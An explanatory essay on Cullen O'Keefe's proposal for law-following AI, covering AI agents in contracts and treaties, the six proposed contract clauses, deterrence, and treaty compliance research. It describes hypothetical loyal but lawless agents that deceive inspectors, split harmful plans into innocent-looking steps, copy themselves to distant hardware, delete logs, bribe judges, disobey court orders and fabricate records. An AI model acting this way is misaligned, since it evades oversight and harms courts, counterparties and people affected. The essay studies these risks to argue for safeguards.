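# Cullen O'Keefe on lawless AI agents and the enforcement of treaties and contracts

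## O'Keefe's 2022 argument about agreements and AI agents

In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person, company or state. Companies and states can act only through agents, such as a director who signs a contract or an engineer who switches off a machine. In April 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, asked what would happen to agreements between companies, and between states, once AI systems did much of this work. O'Keefe argued that some of the most valuable agreements about advanced AI would probably never be made, because neither side could trust the other's AI agents to carry them out. As a remedy, O'Keefe proposed building AI agents that obey the law even when their principals would rather they did not.

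O'Keefe worked for OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. According to LawAI's staff page *Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe is now Managing Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). O'Keefe made the argument in a series of four blog posts. The third post, which is quite short, covers agreements and relies on definitions from the first post and a claim about lawbreaking from the second.

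### Loyal agents and lawful agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. O'Keefe is interested in "stabilizing" agreements, which the parties make before AGI exists about what they will do once it does.

An AI agent is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe (2022) took this definition from Paul Christiano and pointed out that it does not require the agent to obey the law. The agent will stay within the law if its principal wants it to. But if the principal would gain from breaking the law and does not mind doing so, the agent has no independent reason to refrain. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) later called this kind of loyal but lawless agent an "AI henchman" in *Law-Following AI*.

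A law-following AI also serves its principal, but within limits. In 2022, O'Keefe defined it as an AI built to "rigorously comply with some defined set of human-originating rules", interpreting those rules by legal methods and assuming that they apply to it as they would to a human. It obeys them even if its principal doesn't want it to or disobeying would be advantageous. It must do more than keep its expected liability low, since a clever agent could do that by hiding its actions.

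O'Keefe sketched how a law-following agent might decide. It drops any action that is clearly illegal. When it is unsure, it gives all the relevant facts to a human or automated legal adviser, who estimates how a fair and fully informed tribunal would rule. The agent then weighs that estimate against the benefit to its principal. It may therefore still run some legal risk, since an agent that ran none would be useless. The rules it follows need not come from a legislature, because, as O'Keefe observed in a footnote, parties can turn almost any private rule into law between themselves by writing it into a contract.

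### Why the other side would not sign

In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe (2022) considers two countries that lead the development of AGI and rush because each fears the other, sacrificing some safety. Both might do better to stop racing and split the economic gains, which O'Keefe describes as turning a negative-sum contest into a positive-sum one. Other countries might give up military AI in return for security assurances from those that pursue it. Fewer parties would then be developing dangerous systems, which would lower the risk of a catastrophic accident. (O'Keefe notes in a footnote that Ukraine gave up its post-Soviet nuclear arsenal for assurances that Russia later violated.) Similar agreements might cover space colonisation, the welfare of digital minds or democratic control of AGI.

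The parties to all these bargains sign before AGI and perform after it, when one of them may be far stronger than the other. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) later described the problem this creates for states in *Treaty-Following AI*, noting that a country that lags in AI may fear that the leader will go back on a promise to share the benefits once the gap between them has grown large.

A state or company acts only through its agents, so its promises are no more reliable than those agents. O'Keefe argues that if one party cannot show convincingly that its agents will carry out orders to comply, the other will be very reluctant to enter the agreement. The reluctance grows if the first party cannot prevent its agents from working against the parts of the agreement that hurt it. Even if a firm's managers sincerely intend to keep their promise, an agent built to advance the firm's interests may undermine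 the parts that hurt the firm without anyone asking it to. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that outsiders will struggle to tell a violation that a government ordered from one that its agent committed unprompted, and may assume each time that the government ordered it.

O'Keefe gives the example of two firms, X and Y, that lead in developing AGI. They consider a deal to adopt common minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race, and to split the profits. But Y might develop an AGI agent with the objective of maximising the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent, which quietly earns money elsewhere and mails cheques directly to Y's shareholders as an unofficial dividend. X has a claim on Y's profits, but this money never passes through Y and isn't recorded as its profit, so X would struggle to reach it even after discovering the scheme. Y's agent might also corrupt the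 legal process, so that X could not enforce even a good claim at a reasonable cost. X is therefore unlikely to make the deal.

The objective and the conduct do not quite match, since secret cheques raise the share price only if buyers learn of them. This matters little to the argument, because any agent that worked for the benefit of Y's owners and disregarded Y's obligations would give X the same reason to walk away. Y has the same reason to worry about X's agents. O'Keefe concludes only that the deal is "unlikely", and Maas and Olasunkanmi grant that reputation and the threat of retaliation would still support some treaties between states with lawless agents.

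### The six clauses

O'Keefe's solution is to write the agents' design into the agreement. X and Y would agree on six things, each to address a particular danger.

1. Every sufficiently advanced AI agent that either firm trains, uses, benefits from or deploys will be law-following. This is the main protection against an agent that breaks the law for its owner. The words "benefits from" are important, because they reach the cheque-mailing agent, which Y itself neither trained nor deployed.
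2. Each firm may inspect the other's agents, and how the other develops them, through a neutral third party. Without this, X would have only Y's word about what Y had built. The third party owes a duty of confidentiality, so that neither firm can use inspection for industrial espionage.
3. The firms will specifically instruct these agents to assume that the agreement binds them. Otherwise an agent could follow every law that applied to it and still find that the contract was somebody else's obligation.
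4. The firms will generally cause all their agents to give full effect to the agreement. This covers agents outside the first clause, such as human staff and simpler software.
5. In any legal proceeding between the two, neither will use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology. O'Keefe had in mind one side developing AI "super-lawyers". Law-following would be no help here, as there is nothing illegal about having a much better lawyer.
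6. Where a term is ambiguous, the reading that puts more constraints on the agents and their principals prevails. That takes away much of the reward for finding loopholes.

Under these terms, Y's agent could no longer secretly earn money for the shareholders or illegally corrupt a court. O'Keefe concedes that the agreement would probably not be watertight and claims only that it would give the parties much more assurance than they would have without it.

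Most of that assurance comes from the first two clauses together. If Y only promised to share profits after AGI, X would have to trust Y's future conduct, but a promise to build agents of a certain kind, open to inspection, gives X something to check before it has to rely on Y. The scheme therefore depends heavily on whether an inspector can tell a law-following agent from one that merely behaves well under inspection, which is an empirical question. One reader asked why inspectors with that much access would need law at all, when they could check directly that the agent would not harm the other party. A plausible answer is that the parties would later dispute what counts as harm, whereas the agreement gives the inspector a text to test the agent against.

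### An agreement does not bind the agent

O'Keefe explained the third clause in a single footnote, saying that background contract and agency law may not bind the agents, so the parties should stipulate that it does. The gap is wider than the footnote suggests. A contract between X and Y places duties on X and Y, and a treaty places them on states. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey O'Keefe co-authored, confirms that an AI system is not a legal person and at present owes no legal duties to anyone. An agent designed to obey every law addressed to it would therefore currently have none to follow.

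O'Keefe returned to this issue in 2025 and called it the Law-Grounding Problem. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) quotes an earlier piece to the effect that saying AIs should follow the law is at present a bit like saying cows or rocks should. One solution is the "Fictive Approach", under which an AI breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The other is the "Actual Approach", under which legislators place real duties on AI agents and make them "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights.

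In his 2022 posts, O'Keefe relied on fictive duties, both in defining law-following AI and in telling agents to assume that the agreement binds them. By 2025 he preferred actual duties, mainly because AI agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would struggle to say whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. Fictive duties are also hard to apply to rules written only for AI, since no human could violate them.

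Critics have questioned the idea of treating AI agents as legal actors. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that duties without personhood make legal sense but holds that the scheme is feasible only if someone can verify compliance. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants feared the idea would draw attention away from the developers. Others thought that an agent could not fairly be held accountable for breaking a duty unless it had some rights, such as a right to counsel, and O'Keefe and his colleagues concede that this seems correct.

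The third clause would still matter for agreements, though, even if legislators adopted the Actual Approach. General duties under criminal law or the law of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) would not make an AI agent a party to its principal's contracts, any more than an employee is ordinarily a party to the employer's. Maas and Olasunkanmi avoid this issue for treaties by leaving the duties with the state. Their treaty-following AI refuses actions that would breach a designated treaty, which serves as a constraint on the agent's design.

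### When a court gives the order

X feared, in part, that Y's agent would corrupt the courts. O'Keefe gives the supporting argument in his second post, and the most striking part of it concerns a court that works properly.

The post begins with ways a capable agent could keep its principal out of trouble. It could behave innocently under observation, split a harmful plan into small steps that look harmless, run copies of itself on distant hardware or delete its logs. If a case came to court anyway, it could hide assets from creditors, fabricate evidence or bribe witnesses and judges. O'Keefe then asks whether the agent would obey if all this failed and the court ordered the principal to tell it to do something the principal did not want it to do, such as stop or hand over money.

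That depends on what it means to be aligned with a principal, and O'Keefe goes through five meanings from a taxonomy by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. An agent aligned with *instructions* does as it is told, and so it stops. O'Keefe doubts that anyone should want agents this literal, for the reason that King Midas came to regret his wish. An agent aligned with *expressed intentions* probably carries on, because the principal speaks under compulsion and does not intend the agent to comply. O'Keefe put this case informally to alignment researchers at OpenAI, and everyone asked agreed that an intent-aligned agent would not follow an order its principal did not really want followed. If the agent goes by *revealed preferences*, it may notice that the principal seems happy when it continues. If it goes by *informed preferences*, it asks what the principal would want if rational and well informed,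 and if it goes by *interest or well-being*, it asks what is objectively best for the principal. Both questions favour disobedience as long as disobedience leaves the principal better off. (Gabriel's list has a sixth entry, alignment with moral values, which O'Keefe leaves out because it does not concern the relation between agent and principal.)

O'Keefe argues that an AI agent may still disobey a court order even if the threat of punishment for contempt of court makes its principal want it to obey. American law ordinarily gives a complete defence to anyone who proves that they were unable to comply, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Bryan* in 1950. The principal can tell the agent to comply but may be unable to make it do so. An agent that takes this defence into account can therefore ignore the instruction, allowing its principal to escape contempt and keep the gains.

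Certain trusts that shield wealth from creditors already contain a similar clause, under which the trustee disregards instructions that the client gives under legal compulsion. Courts have responded by making impossibility harder to prove, and O'Keefe suggests that they could go further and deny the defence to anyone whose own AI agent refuses to comply. If the threat were credible, the principal would truly want compliance, and the intent-aligned agent would comply. O'Keefe doubts that this would happen in time. The rule might be unfair to a principal whose agent had always obeyed before, judges would probably wait for several such cases, and a capable agent might secretly avoid complying. O'Keefe thinks it more sensible to reform the law before AGI by weakening the defence for people who brought the impossibility on themselves.

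This concession narrows the argument. The law can in principle reach an intent-aligned agent, because a large and certain enough penalty on the principal changes what the principal wants. A gap in the doctrine of contempt and a serious practical problem of detection remain. The difficulty is worse between states because, as O'Keefe notes, treaties often lack a well-functioning legal system to enforce them.

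In the post on agreements, O'Keefe claims only that parties perform through agents and will not sign if they cannot trust those agents. Readers often take this argument to rest on a contrast between human agents, who fear punishment, and AI agents, who would not, but the post never mentions fear of punishment, and the premise about deterrence comes from companion writings.

### Unjust laws, and whose law

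A reader who otherwise welcomed the third post raised two objections that people have continued to raise against the proposal. One is that the law can require immoral acts. A law-following AI under Nazi rule in the 1940s would have handed over any Jews it found, and in an earlier century it would have turned in escaped slaves. The reader added that nobody knows what the laws of Britain or anywhere else will look like in thirty years.

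O'Keefe agreed that this was "tricky" and needed more analysis, drawing on the existing literature about when breaking the law is morally permissible. O'Keefe gave a fuller answer under the first post, in reply to another commenter who had complained that many laws are bad. Pointing to the words "some defined set" in the definition, O'Keefe said that designers would choose which laws an agent follows, so the objection succeeds only if hardly any laws are worth choosing. O'Keefe also bet that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than ones that ignored it.

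Later literature takes the same position in more detail. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law. Kolt and colleagues say flatly that a robustly aligned AI will not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find less extreme cases much harder, such as a tax law that burdens a minority with no political power. An agent that chooses which laws to follow could itself erode the rule of law, and they mention international human rights law as one possible standard for such cases.

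The other objection is that countries have different laws. European data protection rules forbid things that American companies do routinely at home, so an agent that follows the law must first know which country's law applies. O'Keefe fully accepted this objection. In his view, the practical first step is to build AI that can interpret and apply any given legal system, but someone must still decide which system governs, and he did not think the world was close to doing so. Firms might also shop around for lenient jurisdictions. Four years later, Kolt and colleagues still list the candidate jurisdictions without choosing among them: where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where it affects people.

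Both objections are weaker against stabilizing agreements than against law-following AI in general, because the parties to a contract or treaty write the text that their agents will follow and can name the law that governs it. But they cannot exempt themselves from other laws. Two leading firms that agree to share their profits may well be breaching competition law, an issue O'Keefe set aside for the sake of illustration. The issue is harder to ignore once X and Y have installed agents that refuse to act illegally, because those agents might refuse to carry out the deal that the firms installed them to secure.

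## Why punishment deters human agents and may not deter AI agents

When an employee breaks the law for an employer, a court can often punish both the employee personally and the employer under vicarious liability, the rule that makes a principal liable for what its agent did. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court can punish only the people and companies around it. O'Keefe thinks this removes a constraint that the law relies on heavily when the agents are human. He made the point in the last of his 2022 posts (August), in an online discussion with a critic, and in the 2025 article on law-following AI.

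### Where the premise comes from

The August 2022 post concerns an agent that harms somebody while trying to benefit its principal. If the agent is an AI, the threat of liability has to deter the principal or someone else in the causal chain, such as the developer. O'Keefe gives four reasons not to rely on this.

A capable AI agent can often escape detection, or stop anyone from tracing the harm to its principal, so it may usually prefer evasion to compliance. Legal scholars also disagree about whether vicarious liability covers AI agents, and product liability has its own doctrinal problems. Even where vicarious liability applies, it constrains an AI less than a human in the same position, because the human would normally be personally liable as well. O'Keefe thinks it is unwise to hold AI agents to this looser standard.

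The reason O'Keefe finds most decisive is that designers might as well have AI agents follow the law directly. A court can hold a principal liable for an AI's unlawful act only if there is a legal test for whether the AI's conduct was unlawful. A loyal agent will apply that test to its own plans to estimate what they might cost its principal. O'Keefe argues that it is simpler to have the agent reject any plan that fails the test. This also makes evasion pointless, since hiding an act does not make it lawful.

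This shows that a law-following agent needs no more legal skill than one that tries to limit its principal's liability, though it may still be harder to build. A loyal agent already tries to limit liability because liability is bad for its principal. To make it refuse an unlawful act that would profit the principal, developers must also give it a commitment to obeying the law that is strong enough to override its loyalty.

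The argument about deterrence rests only on the human agent's own liability. O'Keefe explained this more fully in the online discussion, where Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether anyone needed to build obedience to law into AI. Shah argued that if developers could align AI with its owner, the law could hold the owner accountable, and the AI would avoid breaking the law for the owner's sake. O'Keefe replied that enforcement works partly because human agents are legally accountable themselves, which gives them an independent reason to obey the law or report violations. If only the owner is accountable, the AI has a reason to hide what it did. O'Keefe expected owners to respond by supervising their agents as little as possible and tacitly letting them break the law.

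Shah answered that the police would have powerful AI too, and that designers could make AI systems more transparent than people. O'Keefe pointed out that police AI would itself need to judge whether another AI's conduct was lawful. He preferred to build that judgement into the agent, which would avoid an arms race between agents that hide and police that search. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether detection can keep up with concealment, which legal argument can't settle.

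### The henchman as Holmes's bad man

O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI henchmen in government would lack one of the strongest constraints on human lawbreaking, "fear of personal ex post liability" (liability after the event). An American official who violates someone's rights risks prosecution and sometimes a civil suit, while an AI henchman would obey the law mainly to keep its principal out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law of agency assumes agents fear personal liability. A human agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions and cannot escape that liability by showing that the principal gave the order.

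Their most detailed example is a prison warden who fabricates a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds a prisoner's medicine. This permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. State law gives the state immunity, but the prisoner can sue the warden personally, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner cannot sue it, and gets no compensation from anyone else because the state is still immune and the medical staff were deceived.

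This example illustrates lost compensation better than lost deterrence. The human warden could already expect the state to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that immunities and indemnities often protect officials from civil suits. Whatever fear restrained him came from the prospect of prosecution or losing his job.

The article barely discusses treaties. In a footnote to a passage about cheaper domestic law enforcement, the authors note that law-following AI could also lower the cost of enforcing private contracts and treaties, and they cite O'Keefe's 2022 post on agreements. They do not argue that states keep their agreements out of fear of personal punishment.

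O'Keefe and colleagues describe the henchman's attitude using the "bad man" from *The Path of the Law* (1897), by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it from the viewpoint of a bad man, who cares only about the material consequences of his acts. On one reading, this man treats the law as a set of incentives and breaks it whenever that pays. A henchman makes the same calculation on its principal's behalf. The philosopher David Luban distinguishes a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs its collection. If Holmes's bad man is read as responding to incentives, O'Keefe and colleagues think the henchman is closer to Luban's very bad man. Firm Y's agent in the 2022 post, which corrupts courts, certainly is.

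The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" on law. People who take this view accept a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct, whether or not they think the rule is morally right. Scholars dispute whether an AI could accept a rule in this sense. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that designers can make an AI behave as if it accepted the rule, whatever its mental state.

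They also cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler as evidence that acceptance of the law is an important reason why people comply. If many people obey the law because they accept it, fear accounts for only part of their obedience, which complicates the premise. A henchman would neither accept the law nor fear punishment.

### A worked example

Personal liability can deter a human official even when the principal expects to gain from breaking an agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breach would gain the principal 100, with a 0.3 chance of detection and a penalty of 200 if detected. The principal's expected penalty is 0.3 × 200 = 60, which is less than the gain, so an AI henchman that counts only its principal's gains and losses goes ahead. A human official in the same post would gain only 5 personally and would face a personal penalty of 50 if detected. The official's expected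 penalty is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than the personal gain, so a self-interested official would refuse.

| Who decides | Gain that counts | Chance of detection | Penalty that counts | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human official | 5 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Refuses |
| Henchman | 100 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | Proceeds |
| Henchman, doubled penalty | 100 | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | Refuses |
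| Henchman, doubled penalty and better concealment | 100 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | Proceeds |

A penalty of 400 on the principal still deters the henchman. The penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, and here that threshold is about 333. But if the henchman can cut the chance of detection to 0.05, the penalty must exceed 2,000, and each further halving of that chance doubles the required penalty.

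The principal could still overcome the official's refusal by paying them. The breach would leave the principal 40 better off and the official 10 worse off, so a payment of 20 would leave both ahead. Personal liability therefore works best when the principal cannot make good the agent's loss, as with a prison sentence rather than a fine that an employer can reimburse. Making the offer is also risky for the principal, because an official who turns it down becomes a witness to it.

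Human agents do not risk punishment for every broken promise. An employee who carries out a company's decision to break a contract is ordinarily not liable for the breach, unless the conduct also amounts to something like fraud. When the employee is not liable, the personal penalty in the example is zero, so replacing the employee with an AI removes no fear of legal liability.

A law-following agent, by contrast, refuses to commit a clearly unlawful breach, regardless of the numbers in the table. In doubtful cases it may take some legal risk, but it gains nothing by hiding the act, because it assumes that a tribunal would know all the facts.

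### Why lawless agents make treaty breaches likelier

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the premise to states and give five reasons why loyal but lawless agents would make deniable treaty breaches more likely.

1. Treaties often forbid things that many human agents would rather not do anyway. A lawless AI has no such scruples and is far likelier to obey an unethical or illegal request.
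2. The AI is less likely to blow the whistle or leak to the press. It also has less reason to fear that other AI agents will, so they can share information more freely.
3. It has little reason to worry about foreign sanctions, frozen assets, travel bans or international criminal liability.
4. It has less reason to worry about its career, or about prosecution at home if a later government disapproves of the breach.
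5. It may be better at hiding what it did and who it did it for.

Only the third and fourth reasons concern personal consequences. The others concern moral refusal, whistleblowing and concealment, and do not depend on officials keeping treaties out of fear. Whistleblowing and concealment also affect the calculation in the worked example, because both change the chance that the principal gets caught. A few disloyal members of a human staff in effect monitor the state, and the state cannot entirely prevent this.

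Moral refusal matters more for some treaties than for others. Many soldiers would refuse to torture a prisoner, but an official who quietly exceeded a limit on AI development might feel patriotic. Replacing that official with an AI would remove little moral resistance to breaking the treaty. Several of the stabilizing agreements that interest O'Keefe are of this kind, such as promises to slow AI development or share profits.

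### Giving the AI something to fear

If an AI agent has nothing to fear from punishment, one response is to design penalties that it would take into account. Nerantzi and Sartor's *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024) proposes this for crimes committed by an AI that no human intended or reasonably foresaw. Its main example is a trading system that is told to maximise profit and learns spoofing, a form of market manipulation in which a trader places large orders intending to cancel them. Criminal law has nobody to punish, because the humans lack a guilty mind and the machine lacks the moral capacities that blame requires. Nerantzi and Sartor think the more tractable problem is a "deterrence gap", since the machine could still respond to incentives.

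Nerantzi and Sartor draw on the economist Gary Becker, who modelled criminals as rational people weighing expected gains against expected penalties. Critics object that real offenders often do not reason this way, and that setting punishments purely for deterrence ignores what the offender deserves. They answer that neither objection applies to a machine that is designed to maximise expected utility and has no moral rights to violate. Lawmakers could therefore set the penalty above the gain and raise it as detection becomes less likely. In the worked example, lawmakers could threaten a machine with a penalty of 2,000 even if proportionality ruled out such a penalty for a person.

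A sanction deters a machine, however, only if it sets back a goal the machine pursues. The trading system pursues its user's profits, so a fine on those profits could deter it, but the user would pay the fine. That is close to vicarious liability, although a court would not have to find the user at fault. Concealment would also remain as profitable as before. Designers could instead make the system treat a sanction as a loss in itself, but they would then already be shaping its motives, which raises O'Keefe's question of why they should not make it avoid the crime directly.

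Nerantzi and Sartor recognise that developers could build machines whose overriding goal is complying with norms, but they still see a case for treating some machines as bad men. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law is closer to O'Keefe's view. It proposes building a legal compliance mechanism into AI agents, possibly based on a deterrence formula, and punishing only humans who fail to include one or who delegate carelessly.

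### Giving the AI something to lose

Another response is to offer AI systems benefits that they would lose by breaking the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. They model the relationship as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each receives 3,000, and if both attack, each receives 1,000. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. This result depends only on the order of the numbers.

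Threatening the AI with penalties does not change this, because it already expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it, and no legal penalty would be worse. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler, who made the same point about capital punishment. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for civil wrongs. Humans and AI systems could then trade repeatedly on a small scale, until each side stood to gain more from future trade than from attacking. They regard these rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

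The proposal does not fit a henchman, which has no aims apart from its principal's. A henchman would use any property it owned on the principal's behalf, so a fine would matter to it only by leaving less to spend. Salib and Goldstein also accept that humans and AI systems could not credibly contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. A stabilizing agreement has a milder version of this problem, because the party that breaks it may by then be too powerful for any court to hold it to the terms.

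The proceedings of the 2025 Cambridge workshop on law-following AI discuss economic rights as a possible fallback if law-following AI arrives too late or does not work. Treating them as a fallback seems right, since an AI with goals of its own is one that developers have failed to align with either its principal or the law.

### Making the owner pay

Shah preferred the remaining option, which is to hold the owner liable and rely on the AI's loyalty to keep it from creating that liability. In support, Shah gave the example of a chauffeur who refuses to exceed the speed limit in a country where the police only enforce a limit ten miles an hour higher. The employer will fire the chauffeur and hire another. Similarly, a principal who finds a law-following agent inconvenient will look for one that doesn't follow the law, unless something prevents it.

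The example shows that law-following AI cannot replace pressure on principals, because someone must make principals use it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They present their proposal as a complement to liability and call for legal requirements on those who develop and deploy agents. In a stabilizing agreement, the other party would apply the pressure, since replacing a law-following agent with a henchman would itself breach the agreement.

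More than forty scholars met at the Cambridge workshop in August 2025, and one of their main disputes was how far liability can work by itself. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the proceedings that some participants thought existing doctrines could give private companies adequate incentives. Anat Lior favoured adapting *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, while Mihailis Diamantis looked to the closely related law of corporate liability. Paul Weitzel added that existing markets and laws would constrain companies even without new regulation.

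Daniel Schwarcz was more sceptical, because companies insure themselves against such claims. Liability then makes companies more careful only if insurers can price the risks of AI accurately or help to reduce them. Cybersecurity insurers have faced a similar task and do not seem to have improved security. It could also be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when an AI uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction.

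Participants disagreed much less about governments, and few contested the claim that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. LawAI had convened the workshop to develop law-following AI, so their agreement can't be taken as a survey of legal opinion, although many of the discussions were critical. The reasons for the claim are familiar from the law on human officials. Immunity blocks many suits, a pardon can cancel a criminal penalty, and damages come out of public funds, so the officials who direct an agent lose little when it breaks the law. Even Gabriel Weil, who defends liability as the indispensable core of AI governance, calls it "a weak tool for influencing the behavior of national governments". Owner liability is therefore a stronger alternative to law-following AI in a contract between two companies than in a treaty, where both owners are states.

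## How far treaty compliance depends on punishing individuals

Most treaties place duties only on states. If a government orders a tariff that a trade agreement forbids, the customs officer who collects it faces no punishment from the other country, so replacing that officer with an AI removes no deterrent. Replacing officials with AIs could remove a deterrent under the few treaties that expose individuals to punishment.

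### Responsible states and punishable people

The UN's International Law Commission codified the rules of state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, anything officials do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state, even if they exceed their orders. A state that breaks a treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage. Other states may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as cutting diplomatic relations. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are steps that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach, such as suspending its own treaty obligations.

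All these consequences fall on the state. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue in *Treaty-Following AI* that the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility could be reinterpreted so that the acts of treaty-following agents count as acts of the state that deploys them. If governments applied the same interpretation to lawless agents, state responsibility would work much as it does now.

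International law makes individuals criminally liable for some acts. The Nuremberg tribunal reasoned in 1946 that such crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law could be enforced only by punishing those men. Today the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, within narrow limits, aggression. If a government secretly trained a larger AI model than a treaty allowed, that would not be one of these crimes, and its officials would risk prosecution only if national law made the breach a crime.

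Some treaties require their parties to make it a crime for individuals to do what the treaty forbids. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, including by "enacting penal legislation". These criminal laws must also cover the state's nationals abroad. A chemist who makes a nerve agent in a government laboratory therefore puts the state in breach of the convention and, if the state has passed the required law, commits a crime.

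But the chemist's own state normally has to prosecute. If the government ordered the work, it is unlikely to charge the person who obeyed, at least until a different government takes over. Article VII therefore works best against private individuals and officials acting without permission. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the implementing statute for spreading chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct.

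Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian government had carried out the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. No Syrian court had tried anyone for the attack by 2021, when the other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention penalised the state by suspending its right to vote in the OPCW.

An AI agent would fall outside part of Article VII because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. But Article VII also forbids a state to permit prohibited activity anywhere under its control, and that duty does not depend on who or what carries it out. People who tell an AI to make a chemical weapon would still be liable. The article would not cover an agent that makes one on its own initiative, with no human at fault.

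### Why states keep their treaties

Most explanations of compliance have little to do with officials' fear of punishment. One is reciprocity, meaning that a state keeps its side of a bargain because it would otherwise lose the other side's performance. Another is reputation, since a state that breaks one treaty will find it harder to conclude the next. An official may care about these consequences, but they fall on the country. A loyal AI agent would also take them into account, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect reciprocity and reputation to keep supporting some treaties. However, neither deters a breach that the agent can hide.

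Sanctions by other states depend more on personal fear. A trade embargo hurts the country, but governments also freeze the assets of named officials and ban them from travelling. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that an AI has no assets to freeze and no travel to restrict. The minister who deploys it can still be sanctioned in both ways, so these sanctions would still deter the people who give orders, but not their AI subordinates.

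In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued instead that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change how a country works. If they are right, threatening officials achieves little, because the officials did not choose the breach. Clearer rules, money and technical help would do more. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that states already struggle to make their human agents comply, for reasons of bureaucratic capacity and organisational culture. AI agents might help, for example by keeping better records of a chemical industry, but a loyal agent could also make ambiguous wording a bigger problem by searching for whatever reading suits its principal.

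The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks high partly because many treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. When a treaty demands a real sacrifice, they argued, states are more tempted to cheat and the parties need stronger enforcement. Stabilizing agreements might ask a leading country to give up its lead or share enormous profits, so good compliance with undemanding treaties is weak evidence that states would keep such agreements.

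Downs and colleagues, however, used "enforcement" to mean penalties that other states impose on the violator, whether or not the treaty mentions them. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2014) studied agreements that contain no inducements to comply and concluded that some can still be enforced, because their drafters left enforcement informal. Readers therefore can't infer much about the penalties for a breach from the lack of a penalty clause.

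O'Keefe treated the weak legal enforcement of treaties as a further difficulty in controlling AI agents, but it also narrows the difference between AI agents and human officials. If courts rarely enforce treaties against anyone, officials have little legal punishment to fear for breaking them, so a state that replaces them with AI loses less deterrence than a company that replaces its employees.

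### What the statistics can show

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They reviewed 224 quantitative studies and combined the 82 of higher quality in a meta-analysis. The project took ten years and involved searching 11 databases and sifting 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not.

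For those other fields, the team looked for features of treaty design associated with better results. Of the features drafters could choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed promise. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman give as examples financial sanctions on countries and expulsion from treaty bodies. The researchers had planned, in their protocol *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, to look at legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming". The finding therefore supports enforcement in general, but it cannot show that punishing officials helps.

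The success of trade treaties suggests that punishing individuals is often unnecessary. A country can answer an unlawful tariff with one of its own, without anyone prosecuting a trade minister. International law does most to punish individuals in human rights and the laws of war, yet treaties in those fields showed no measurable overall effect. This comparison is weak evidence against personal liability, though. A government gains nothing by torturing its own citizens in response to torture elsewhere, so these treaties lack the reciprocity that helps trade agreements, whether or not individuals are punished.

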